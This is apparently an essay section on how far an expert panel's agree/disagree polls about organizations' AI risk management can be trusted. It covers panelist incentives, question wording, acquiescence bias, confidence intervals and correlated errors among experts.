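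Firms that sell testing, audits or certification have a similar interest. Armilla AI, where the panelist Philip Dawson works, assesses AI models for customers. The Responsible AI Institute is a nonprofit, but it offers its members conformity assessments and benchmarks, so it too benefits when organizations want assurance. Carrier's complaint about undisclosed residual risk supports the case for the independent audits that ForHumanity promotes. Campaigners and academic critics usually have less money at stake, but they can find it embarrassing to say that a problem they have publicly warned about for years is under control.

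Company officers gain if their own firms look sound, but this gives them less reason to praise "organizations" in general than it might seem. An officer can say that most organizations are behind and let readers assume that the officer's own firm is an exception. An officer who runs a responsible AI program may even benefit from a gloomy result when asking for a bigger budget.

Nearly everyone on the panel has some professional stake in responsible AI being worthwhile. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Mature RAI Programs Can Help Minimize AI System Failures*, 17 of 20 panelists agreed that mature responsible AI programs minimize failures. They may be right, but none of the panelists quoted compares failure rates at companies with and without such programs. Tae Wan Kim, a business ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, strongly agreed, reasoning that an AI system that fails ethically isn't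 really successful. That makes part of the claim true by definition, so no evidence about companies could count against that part.

Panelists whose opinions match their interests may still be answering in good faith. People who think that companies neglect AI risk are more likely to take jobs working on it, so the opinion may well have come before the interest. The known answers also don't closely match the panelists' interests. Leopold and Rainer Hoffmann, both company officers, disagreed with the 2024 statement, as Carrier did. The academic Teemu Roos agreed. Shankar, whose institute offers assessments, told MIT Sloan Management Review that leading organizations already had the foundations for complying with the EU AI Act. A panelist's interest is a reason to ask for their evidence, but it doesn't alone show that they are wrong.

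### When experience makes a judgment reliable

Most panelists' comments give reasons but no data, so many of the answers are probably intuitive judgments based on experience. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, describes when such judgments deserve trust. Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgment, and Klein for studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree but concluded that intuition becomes reliable under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the cues people notice to predict what happens next, and people must have long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players and experienced fire commanders meet these conditions. Stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't, although they may feel just as confident.

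Judgments about whether organizations in general manage AI risk well enough do badly on both. The environment keeps changing. Leopold wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2024 that hallucinations (false statements that generative AI presents as fact) had not been a common problem a year or so earlier. A manager who had learned which warning signs mattered in 2021 might have learned little about hallucinations. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, told MIT Sloan Management Review that organizations were still trying out risk management methods that were "not proven to be effective". If so, a panelist who sees a company adopt one of these methods doesn't yet know how much safer the company is.

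Feedback is slow and can mislead. Yasodara Cordova, a researcher at the Brazilian identity company Unico IDtech, noted in the same article that organizations needed nearly a decade of privacy regulation before they began to manage privacy risk better. A company with no AI incidents may have good controls, or it may just be lucky. MIT Sloan Management Review's 2023 article on investment added that companies investing very little may find no problems because they aren't looking. Panelists also get no feedback from the panel, since nobody can score their answers.

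Kahneman and Klein also describe how people can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors, for example, may be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an engineer who has tested 50 chatbots may be able to tell quickly that the next one will leak customer data, since the tests soon show whether such hunches are right. That skill doesn't carry over to judging thousands of companies whose chatbots the engineer has never seen.

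These conditions apply to intuition. A panelist who reasons from good data doesn't need to meet them, but then the answer's reliability comes from the data, which a reader can consult directly. Leopold supported her 2024 answer partly with a 2022 study in which only 6% of surveyed companies had a robust responsible AI foundation. That is sensible, but a reader who already knows about the study risks counting it twice, because her answer is included in the 62%. Marwala told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023 that only 20% of the companies aware of AI risks were investing in responsible AI programs. The article gives no source for the figure, so it is hard to know whether it was a finding or an impression.

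Listening to the most eminent members may not solve the problem. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Mark Burgman and colleagues asked groups of specialists, in fields such as ecology and biosecurity, to predict how well they and their peers would answer questions about their subject. The specialists then estimated the answers, which the researchers could check. Members of a group largely agreed about who the best experts were, and they gave higher ratings to people with more experience and stronger reputations. But the ratings were a poor guide to whose answers were accurate.

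In a much larger study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics. The better-known forecasters tended to be somewhat less accurate than the others.

The finding doesn't show that expertise is useless, because everyone in Burgman's groups was already a specialist, and when people differ little in knowledge, their ranking can't predict much. It also concerns questions with correct answers, and whether something is done "sufficiently" has no correct answer until somebody sets a standard. Still, it is a good reason not to give an answer extra weight just because the panelist has a grand title. Members of the AI panel are prominent partly because they speak and write well about AI, which is a different skill from estimating how many companies test the systems they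 buy. Burgman and colleagues recommended broad groups, structured questions and feedback. The AI panel is fairly broad, but it doesn't use structured questions or feedback.

### What practitioners can see

Practitioners are best placed to know things that other people don't. Suppose the retailer with the refund chatbot requires a manager to approve each update before launch. Staff are in a hurry, so they launch on Friday and the manager signs on Monday. An auditor who checks only that every update has a signature will find nothing wrong, but the engineers know that the control doesn't work. They also know about the chatbot's wrong answers that a colleague fixed without filing a report.

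Some panelists' comments draw on this kind of knowledge. Leopold disagreed in 2023 that programs effectively address the risks of third-party tools because, in her experience, they focus mainly on tools the organization built itself. David Hardoon, then at UnionBank of the Philippines, told MIT Sloan Management Review that programs often fail to extend their risk assessments to the systems around a model, so they can miss the risks of connecting an outside tool. Dawson remarked that many companies don't carry out tailored assessments of the outside tools they buy. His employer would benefit if they did, but he is also well placed to notice that they don't.

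Insiders probably have a lot to report. In the executive survey the magazine cited in its article on mature programs, 70% of respondents acknowledged at least one AI system failure. Many failures never reach the news, and a panel of outside critics would know little about them.

Practitioners who change employers can also compare companies. Walsh held senior jobs at Vodafone, Levi Strauss and Prudential Financial before joining Harvard Business School, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. But all four organizations are large and well known, so she might have learned little from them about small firms, which Sambuli, quoted in the same publication, calls the bulk of organizations in many economies. Even insiders miss things at their own companies. Staff can, for example, use public AI tools without telling anyone, as BCG's client feared.

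Panelists sometimes recognize these limits. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that in 2022 many were reluctant to generalize about how executives think of responsible AI, which is easier than generalizing about risk management at all organizations.

The organizers could make better use of practitioners by asking what they have seen, such as how many of the last ten AI launches they worked on went ahead before the required review was finished. Some would answer only if the organizers promised not to name them or their employers. The answers would still come from a small, unrepresentative group, but they would be based on direct observation.

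## How wording and answer scales shape the result

A panelist who has seen inside hundreds of organizations still has to reduce that knowledge to one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". To find out how much of it is lost, survey researchers compare agree-or-disagree items with item-specific questions, whose answers name the thing measured. For example, respondents might rate their agreement with "I am usually happy" on a five-point scale, or answer "How often are you happy?" on a scale from "never" to "always".

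### The extra work of agreeing or disagreeing

Dykema, Garbarski and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Trust in Medical Researchers*, describe seven steps in answering an agree-or-disagree item. For the 2024 statement that organizations are "sufficiently expanding" their risk management capabilities, a panelist would have to:

1. understand the statement
2. work out what it is meant to measure, which is roughly how fast capabilities are growing compared with the need for them
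3. form an opinion about this, such as "fairly fast"
4. place that opinion on an imaginary scale from slow to fast
5. place "sufficiently" on the same scale and judge the distance between the two
6. decide whether that distance amounts to agreement, disagreement or neither
7. choose one of the five answers.

If the organizers asked how fast capabilities were growing and offered "fairly fast" as an answer, panelists could skip steps 4 to 6. Step 5 is especially hard here because they have no agreed standard for "sufficiently".

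When a questionnaire has a long list of statements with the same five answer options, some people skim. This is less of a problem for the panel, whose members get one statement at a time and usually have to explain their answer.

People can also disagree with a statement for opposite reasons. Saris, Revilla and colleagues give the example "I am generally a happy person" in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* (2010). Someone who disagrees may be unhappy, or neither happy nor unhappy. They may be happy 55% of the time and think that is too little for "generally". Or they may always be happy and find "generally" too weak.

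A panelist could disagree with the 2024 statement because they think organizations are not expanding risk management at all, are expanding it too slowly, or have little need to expand it. The last reason is fairly good news, and David Hardoon of Aboitiz Data Innovation gave one close to it. The 62% who disagreed could include panelists with each of these reasons.

"Strongly" is also ambiguous, because some people use it to say that the situation is extreme and others to say that they are sure. A panelist who is certain that organizations fall slightly short might strongly disagree, while one who suspects that they fall far short might only disagree. The editors add the two "disagree" answers together, so they at least don't have to decide what "strongly" meant.

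### What the European experiments found

Saris and colleagues measured how much the format matters in four experiments within the European Social Survey, for which interviewers question random samples of people in many European countries. In one experiment, run in 14 countries, everyone first answered three item-specific questions about how often doctors do certain things, on a scale from "never or almost never" to "always or almost always". About an hour later, one group said how far they agreed that doctors "usually" do these things, and another how far they agreed that doctors "rarely" do them. Because people were assigned to these groups at random, differences between the groups' answers should mostly come from the wording.

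The researchers then estimated the quality of each question, which is its reliability multiplied by its validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from their opinions rather than their habits in using the scale. For the statement that family doctors "usually" treat patients as equals, reliability was .59 and validity was .68, so quality was .40. Differences in opinion therefore explained 40% of the variation in answers, and random error and scale habits explained the rest.

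| Subject | Item-specific | Agree or disagree ("usually") | Agree or disagree ("rarely") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors keep the whole truth from patients | .21 | .48 | .20 |
| Family doctors treat patients as equals | .76 | .40 | .18 |
| Doctors discuss a treatment with the patient before deciding on it | .74 | .37 | .20 |

For the second and third subjects, the item-specific questions were about twice as good as the better agree-or-disagree version. The other three experiments, on people's jobs and on immigration, also favored item-specific questions. In the experiment on jobs, people rated how true some statements were before they answered the item-specific questions, which still did better in nine of ten countries.

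Offering more degrees of agreement doesn't seem to improve agree-or-disagree items. In one of the immigration experiments, items with five answers had a quality of .44 to .47, but those with 11 answers had only .21 to .32. An item-specific scale with 11 answers scored .76 to .81 on the same subjects. So the panel's organizers probably couldn't solve the problem by offering a finer scale of agreement.

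These figures describe how well a question separates people with different opinions, not whether the overall percentage who disagree is too high or too low. Random errors can make a panel look more divided than it is. Suppose 16 of 20 panelists think risk management is inadequate, and each has a one in five chance of marking the wrong side of the scale by mistake. On average, 12.8 of the 16 would give the critical answer, along with 0.8 of the other four. That makes 13.6 of 20, or 68%, when the true figure is 80%.

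The first row of the table may be the most relevant to the panel. Even the item-specific question about whether doctors keep the truth from patients had a quality of only .21, and the other 79% of the variation in its answers was random error. Saris and colleagues think this is probably because respondents don't know what doctors do. Patients can't easily tell what a doctor has left out, though they can tell whether the doctor treats them as an equal. The "usually" version did better here, at .48, but its quality ranged from .10 in Luxembourg to .94 in Portugal, so the average is hard to interpret.

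Panelists who judge "organizations" are much like those patients, since most of them have seen inside only a few. A better question would make their opinions clearer, but they still wouldn't know how the other organizations manage AI risk.

### Studies that found no advantage

Not every comparison favors item-specific questions. In *Much ado about acquiescence*, Lelkes and Weiss (2015) compared the two formats on political efficacy, people's sense that they can influence politics, using two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study. The item-specific questions were no more reliable or valid than the agree-or-disagree ones, even among the respondents most likely to agree with any statement, whose answers should have improved most with the change of format. Lelkes and Weiss concluded that either agree-or-disagree questions do little harm or item-specific questions don't fix the problem.

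Dykema and colleagues found the agree-or-disagree format more reliable than an item-specific format, in which the answer options are written to fit each question. They randomly gave 64 people in Wisconsin one of two versions of an 11-question scale on trust in medical researchers. On a measure of how consistently people answered the questions, where 1 is perfect, the agree-or-disagree version scored .85 and the item-specific version .60. A habit of agreeing with everything probably doesn't explain the difference, because about half the statements were favorable to researchers and half unfavorable, so anyone who agreed with all of them would have looked inconsistent.

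But consistent answers can still be poor measures of trust. The researchers tested whether people who trusted medical researchers more were also more willing to take part in medical research. Neither version was clearly better, though with 32 people per version, the study could have detected only a large difference.

The item-specific version had problems too. People gave no usable answer to 10% of its questions, compared with 3% in the agree-or-disagree version. On the questions where the last answer expressed the most trust, people chose that answer 32% of the time. In the agree-or-disagree version, the last answer was "strongly disagree", and people chose it 4% of the time. Listeners tend to favor the answer they heard last, especially when the answers change from question to question. This tendency should matter less for panelists who can read the answers.

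A 2022 review in *Research in Social and Administrative Pharmacy* covered studies that compared agree-or-disagree questions with item-specific ones. On validity, three studies favored item-specific questions, six found no consistent difference, and none favored agree-or-disagree. On reliability, five favored item-specific questions, two favored agree-or-disagree, and two found no difference. Item-specific questions are therefore probably the better choice, but switching to them won't always improve the answers. The gain may also be a different size for a panel of experts than it was in the European experiments.

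### Acquiescence

The best-known objection to agree-or-disagree items is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Saris and colleagues mention more than a hundred studies that have found it and describe three explanations. Some people agree to be polite, some assume the researchers believe the statement and defer to them, and some look for reasons the statement might be true and stop when they find one. Deference seems the least likely of these on the AI panel, whose members are used to giving their own opinions in public.

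Researchers can measure acquiescence by randomly giving people a statement or its opposite. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, did this with true-or-false questions about American politics. Some respondents saw "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others saw a version saying he "DID NOT". If nobody acquiesced, the share who accepted the first version should match the share who rejected the second, so the gap between the two shares measures acquiescence.

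The average gap was 4.9 percentage points in a sample of about 3,000 people from a high-quality survey panel. It was 11.7 points in a sample from a cheaper platform with more careless and fraudulent answers, and 14.7 points in an earlier survey on that platform. In the two lower-quality samples, people who reported more education appeared to acquiesce more. This pattern disappeared in the high-quality sample, so Cruz and colleagues concluded that it came from bad data, including people who lied about having a postgraduate degree.

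People who knew more about politics also did not acquiesce less, so it would be risky to assume that experts are immune. But the better sample showed no significant gap on one very widely covered story, about pets in Springfield, Ohio. People may rely less on the wording when they already know about the particular claim, and panelists have usually thought about AI risk before.

Five percentage points is one vote in a panel of 20. If acquiescence affects a statement and its opposite equally, each result is off by half that gap, or about half a vote. The editors couldn't distinguish that error from the effect of one member skipping the question that month. The actual gap for the AI panel could be larger or smaller, since *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) reports that the size of the bias varies between samples and with what researchers are trying to measure.

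### The 2023 and 2024 statements

The panel's results include a rough check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In 2023, 63% agreed that most responsible AI programs were unprepared for generative AI. In 2024, 62% disagreed that organizations were sufficiently expanding risk management. Agreement was the unfavorable answer in 2023 and the favorable one in 2024, so acquiescence would make organizations look worse in the first result and better in the second. A panel that agreed with everything would have endorsed both statements.

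The table shows what the results would have been without acquiescence, assuming that acquiescence affects both kinds of statement equally and was as strong here as in two of the surveys Cruz and colleagues analyzed.

| Assumed gap | 2023: programs are unprepared | 2024: expansion is not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| None (as reported) | 63% | 62% |
| 4.9 points | 61% | 64% |
| 14.7 points | 56% | 69% |

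The critics keep their majority in every row. They would have lost it in 2023 only if three of the 12 panelists who agreed had done so solely because of the wording. Even then, a tendency to agree with statements couldn't explain the critical majority in 2024, when critics had to disagree with the statement.

The year, the subject and most of the known members changed between the two polls, so this still isn't a controlled test. Any of these changes could have moved the result by much more than a habit of agreeing would. Perhaps organizations improved in that year but the new members were harsher, and the two changes canceled out. Even so, the two results are good evidence that a habit of agreeing didn't create the critical majorities.

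Another possible weakness of the 2023 statement is that a panelist who thought programs were prepared had to disagree that they were "unprepared", which is a kind of double negative. In the experiment on doctors, the "rarely" statements were less reliable than the "usually" ones, and Saris and colleagues note that people make more mistakes when they have to disagree with a negative statement. Some of the four panelists who disagreed in 2023, or some of the 12 who agreed, may have given an answer they didn't intend, though their comments would usually reveal this.

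Two polls from 2023 allow a closer comparison. In the first poll that year, MIT Sloan Management Review reports, half of 18 panelists agreed that responsible AI programs "effectively address" the risks of third-party tools. The next was the generative AI poll, with 19 panelists. Nine people agreed with the first statement and only seven didn't agree with the second, so if all 18 were among the 19, at least two people agreed with both.

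One of them was Riyanka Roy Choudhury of Stanford's CodeX center, who strongly agreed with both statements. Her comments suggest a better explanation than acquiescence, which could produce the same answers. She took the first statement to be about what programs are for, and on the second she told MIT Sloan Management Review that existing frameworks predated the sudden risks of generative AI. The other panelist or panelists needn't have contradicted themselves either, because a program can handle ordinary purchased software well and still be unprepared for a new kind of AI.

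The organizers could test the effect of wording by randomly giving half the panel the 2024 statement and the other half its opposite, as Cruz and colleagues recommend for researchers who have to use the agree-or-disagree format. But the panel is too small for the test to reveal much. If 29 members split into groups of 15 and 14, and about 62% of them are critical, chance alone would give the difference between the groups a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points, so a five-point effect would be undetectable.

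### What a neutral answer means

The way a headline groups midpoint answers ("neither agree nor disagree") can change it more than acquiescence is likely to (the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content). In the 2023 poll on investment, 11 of 13 panelists were "reluctant to agree". At least three of them chose the midpoint (Philip Dawson of Armilla AI, Triveni Gandhi of Dataiku and Linda Leopold of H&M), so at most eight of the 13 disagreed.

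The number who disagreed may be lower. Giuseppe Manai, a cofounder of the software company Stemly, told MIT Sloan Management Review that it was "difficult to determine" whether investments were adequate, and Aisha Naseer of Huawei said it was "not evident". If Manai and Naseer also chose the midpoint, only six people disagreed. The table shows what the editors could have reported in each case.

| Way of counting | Three at the midpoint | Five at the midpoint |
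|---|---|---|
| Did not agree | 11 of 13 (85%) | 11 of 13 (85%) |
| Disagreed | 8 of 13 (62%) | 6 of 13 (46%) |
| Disagreed, among those who took a side | 8 of 10 (80%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |

None of these numbers is clearly the right one, because panelists choose the midpoint for different reasons. Manai and Naseer sound undecided, and if so, they shouldn't be counted as critics. But Dawson should be, since he told MIT Sloan Management Review that investment in AI capabilities "continues to vastly outstrip" investment in safety and that companies were falling further behind.

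"Reluctant to agree" accurately describes all 11, but readers can easily misread it as "disagree". Counting everyone who doesn't agree as one group can also make neutral panelists look like critics when the statement is positive, and satisfied when it is negative, as in the poll on generative AI. The three neutral panelists in that poll would then count as content with how prepared programs were, although one of them, Leopold, was not.

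### Wording effects among AI researchers

Some of the best evidence that wording affects experts' answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of its fall 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Among other things, the group asked them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

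The researchers randomly gave people one of two versions of the question. In the first, people said how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the second, they gave the chance that the event would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both versions produce a curve of probability over time, so the forecasts should be about the same. But the 50% point was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's. Perhaps seeing "50 years" on the page made a distant date seem more reasonable. The same pattern appeared in earlier waves. Grace and colleagues didn't know which version was more accurate, so they weighted them equally.

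Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" went with an even bigger difference. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to fully automate every occupation until 2116. This is odd, because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The gap was over 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 waves.

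Wording may not explain the whole gap between the answers about tasks and those about occupations. Only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, people had to consider four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Grace and colleagues couldn't say what caused the gap.

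*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports that question framing also affected forecasts of human-level AI in a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

The 2023 wave seems to be the latest from AI Impacts with published results. As of January 2026, the AI Impacts blog listed a reanalysis of that wave and answers to questions about its methods, but no newer wave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still called the 2023 wave the most recent large expert survey.

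Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers polled favored "slowing or stopping" the development of the most advanced AI. Like the panel's headline figures, this share combines two answers, and people who want slightly slower development may hold very different views from those who want it to end.

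A change of format doubled the median number of years in these researchers' forecast, even though the questions were about their own field. Forecasting decades ahead is unusually hard, so panelists judging the present may be less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts could measure the effect because it used two versions and had many hundreds of respondents, but the AI panel's members all see one version, so nobody knows how different the 62% would have been with another.

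### Rewriting the 2024 statement

Dykema and colleagues turned agree-or-disagree items into item-specific questions by finding the word that set the threshold and asking directly about what it measured. One statement was that medical researchers "never" hide information about risks. "Never" is about frequency, so the new question was how often researchers hide such information, with answers from "never" to "extremely often".

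In the 2024 statement the threshold word is "sufficiently", and it applies to "expanding". The underlying subject is therefore how fast organizations' capabilities are growing compared with the risks. An item-specific version could be:

*Over the past 12 months, how fast have organizations' capabilities for managing AI-related risks grown, compared with those risks?*

- *Much more slowly*
- *Somewhat more slowly*
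- *At about the same pace*
- *Somewhat faster*
- *Much faster*
- *I have not seen enough organizations to judge*

Leopold, who doubted that the expansion was happening fast enough, would probably choose one of the first two answers. Hardoon could choose "at about the same pace" if he thought organizations had expanded risk management only a little but hadn't needed to do more, and nobody would then count him as alarmed. Katia Walsh of Harvard Business School, who objected in MIT Sloan Management Review to the word "sufficiently", would have to say how far organizations had fallen behind. The last answer separates panelists who don't know from those who think the two have kept pace, whereas the old midpoint could have included both.

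"Organizations" and "AI-related risks" are as broad as before, and the question is only about speed. The current level of risk management needs a separate question, such as "How much of the AI risk management they need do most organizations have now?", with answers from "almost none" to "all or nearly all". A panelist who thought organizations had less than half of what they needed but were catching up could then report both views, which the single answer available in 2024 did not allow.

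## When agreement among experts is evidence

Even when a question is well worded, how much the panelists' agreement matters depends on how they formed their views. Suppose a reader has heard one well-informed panelist argue that organizations neglect AI risk. If 11 others agree because of things they have each seen, the case becomes much stronger. But if all 12 got the idea from the same report, the other 11 add almost nothing, and the reader would do better to look at the report.

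### What a small panel reveals about other experts

In the 2023 poll on generative AI, 12 of 19 panelists (63%) agreed that most responsible AI programs were unprepared. Even if they had been a random sample of experts, the share among all experts could be quite different. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. For small samples they often use the Wilson interval. If a share *p* of *n* people agree, it is:

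(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 12 of 19, the interval runs from about 41% to 81%, so the poll is compatible with anything from a minority of experts agreeing to a large majority. The 2024 result on risk management is only slightly more precise. If the 29 people known to have answered were the whole panel, 62% is 18 people, and the interval runs from 44% to 77%.

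These intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the error caused by the organizers choosing the members themselves. Quadrupling the panel would roughly halve the interval, but it wouldn't reduce that second error if the organizers chose the new members the same way.

The intervals also measure only the uncertainty about what other experts think. Polling every expert in the world would eliminate sampling error, but the experts could still be wrong.

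### When a majority is more reliable than one person

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. His result, now called the jury theorem, applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, each voter has the same probability of being right, and the votes are independent. If the group is large enough, the majority is almost certain to be right when that probability is above 50% and almost certain to be wrong when it is below 50%.

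If 19 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 81% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 19% of the time, so a reader would do better to ask a single voter.

Independence here means that someone who already knows the correct answer can learn nothing about one member's vote from another's. Independent members can still agree often, because they may all be responding to the truth. They stop being independent when something else pushes their votes the same way. Suppose 10 of the 19 adopt the conclusion of one report, which has a 60% chance of being right. Those 10 are a majority, so the other nine can't change the result, and the panel is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single member.

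The 2024 statement on risk management doesn't clearly meet any of these conditions. It has no correct answer without a standard for "sufficiently". Even with a standard, we wouldn't know whether panelists are right more than half the time on such questions, because nobody has checked. The panelists also probably make some of the same errors.

### How shared errors shrink a panel

The effect of shared errors is easiest to calculate when each member gives a number, such as the percentage of companies that test their AI systems for bias. Suppose each member's error has a variance of σ². If the errors are independent, the average of *n* answers has a variance of σ²/*n*, so a bigger panel is more accurate. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance for a panel of *m* independent members, σ²/*m*, and solving for *m*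 gives the effective panel size:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A ρ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means everyone makes the same error. A panel of 20 members with a ρ of 0.3 has an effective size of 20/6.7, or about three.

| Average correlation of errors (ρ) | 20 members are worth | 40 members are worth | Upper limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | None |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 8.2 | 10 |
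| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

The formula is only a rough guide for a vote, but it shows how much the number of independent people could matter. If people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, compared with 81% for a majority of 19.

Nobody knows ρ for the AI panel. Estimating it would require many questions with known answers, to see whether members tend to be wrong together. ρ is unlikely to be close to zero, because members follow the same news about AI failures, read many of the same reports, and often belong to the same professional circle. The magazine's executive survey may be one of those reports. If panelists had read it before they answered the 2023 statement on investment, their agreement partly repeated the survey's findings.

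Their comments on the EU AI Act may include another shared error. In MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute and Tom Mooney of the electronics company Harman both expected enforcement to start slowly because it had done so under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The comparison is reasonable, but if it is misleading, both are wrong for the same reason.

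The table suggests that the organizers would gain more from choosing members with different backgrounds than from adding members. Lowering ρ from 0.3 to 0.1 more than doubles the effective size of a panel of 20, while doubling the membership with ρ at 0.3 barely increases it. An insurer who has handled claims and an engineer who has tested models will probably make different mistakes, whereas two heads of responsible AI at large companies may make the same ones.

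### What produces agreement among economists

Gordon and Dahl (2013), in *Views among Economists*, studied when members of the University of Chicago's panel of economists agree, using the panel's answers to 80 questions between September 2011 and October 2012. They measured consensus as the share of economists who did not oppose the most common view. They found that consensus averaged 94% and that nobody opposed the most common view on 32 of the questions.

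This is a generous measure, because it treats uncertain economists as part of the consensus. For example, 54% disagreed or strongly disagreed that the US Federal Reserve's new policies in 2011 would raise growth by at least one percentage point the next year, and 41% were uncertain. This counted as full consensus because nobody agreed. When Gordon and Dahl instead defined consensus as everyone giving the same answer (agree, uncertain or disagree), 30% of responses differed from the most common answer.

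By the generous measure, the AI panel's consensus on generative AI in 2023 was 79%, since four of 19 panelists disagreed with the majority. Its consensus on the EU AI Act was 80%, although the editors called the panel divided. Both figures are well below the economists' average.

The economists agreed more when there was more research to go on. Questions with a large academic literature had 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers, and eight points fewer answers that rejected the consensus, than questions with none. These are big differences, because only about 25% of all answers were uncertain and 6% rejected the consensus. One of the most divisive statements, that fracking for natural gas would significantly stimulate US exports of goods, had no obvious connection to party politics, but there was little research on it. Gordon and Dahl sorted the questions by amount of research themselves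 and called this a "judgment call", so another researcher might have found a somewhat different effect.

Gordon and Dahl's explanation for the consensus is that economists start with different beliefs and evidence gradually brings them together. If so, consensus is a useful sign that the evidence is strong. But a bias that almost all economists share would also produce consensus. Gordon and Dahl looked for rival camps, such as conservatives and liberals or graduates of different schools, and found none; comparing such groups could not have revealed a bias common to the whole panel.

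The same problem affects their estimate of how closely pairs of economists agreed. After adjusting for how the panel as a whole tended to answer each question, they found an average correlation of 0.083. If ρ were 0.083, 20 economists would provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones. But the adjustment also removes any error that everyone shares, so the correlation between the economists' errors could be much higher.

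Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who Said or What Said*, tested 2,425 economists in 19 countries for bias. Participants rated their agreement with statements by prominent economists. Without telling them, Javdani and Chang randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream economist, to a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or to nobody. Participants agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to the less mainstream economist or to nobody.

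That can be reasonable, because a respected economist's support is some evidence for a claim. But Javdani and Chang found no sign that reasonable deference explained the results. Changing or removing the name did not affect how confident participants were in their evaluations. The change affected specialists in the relevant area about as much as other economists, although specialists should have needed a famous name less. The effect also varied substantially with economists' political orientation. Some of the agreement on the Chicago panel may therefore come from a shared sense of whose ideas are respectable. If AI experts are similar, one prominent person's claim that companies are unprepared could influence many panelists' votes.

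Research probably contributes little to agreement among experts on AI risk management. Many publications discuss principles and frameworks, but few seem to test whether the methods reduce harm. A good study would compare harm at similar organizations with and without a particular control, but few companies publish enough about their failures to make this possible. In Gordon and Dahl's classification, the 2024 statement would probably belong with the questions that have little or no literature. A majority on such a question may reflect what panelists already believed more than what anyone has measured.

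### The economists' vote on AI

The economists also voted on AI risk in *Regulating AI*, a poll by the Clark Center at Chicago's Booth School that seems to date from mid-2024. The US panel voted on whether potential harms from AI "are better assessed by market deployment" than by seeking to slow research and implementation. The European panel voted on roughly the opposite statement, that slowing the use of AI would be a more effective way to assess harms than putting it on the market.

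| Votes | Agree or strongly agree | Uncertain | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: market deployment is better | 8 (22%) | 17 (47%) | 11 (31%) |
| US, weighted by confidence | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| Europe: slowing AI is better | 10 (26%) | 18 (46%) | 11 (28%) |
| Europe, weighted by confidence | 29% | 37% | 34% |

The percentages exclude two Americans with no opinion and eight people on each panel who did not answer. On both panels "uncertain" was the most common answer, as Gordon and Dahl's findings would suggest for a subject with little research. Larry Samuelson of Yale, who answered "uncertain" and rated his confidence 1 out of 10, told the Clark Center that people have never had to judge or limit the damage such a technology might do.

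Slightly more people disagreed than agreed with each statement, although the statements point in opposite directions. Several economists rejected the choice itself. William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed that market deployment was better, but his vote didn't mean he supported slowing AI. He commented, "Neither actually. Need oversight."

When the center weights votes by confidence, a vote with a confidence of 8 counts as much as eight votes with a confidence of 1. This reduced the uncertain share of the US vote from 47% to 40%, but it can also have odd results. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford was uncertain with a confidence of 10, perhaps meaning that she was sure nobody knew. Her vote counted ten times as much as that of Liran Einav, also of Stanford, who strongly agreed with a confidence of 1.

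Weighting answers by confidence helps if people are more confident when they know more. Gordon and Dahl found this partly true. Economists answering in their own field were about 0.7 points more confident on the 10-point scale, and confidence was about 1.2 points higher on questions with a large literature. But economists with doctorates from Chicago were about 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley, and men were more confident than women. Some of the extra weight therefore goes to people who are just more sure of themselves.

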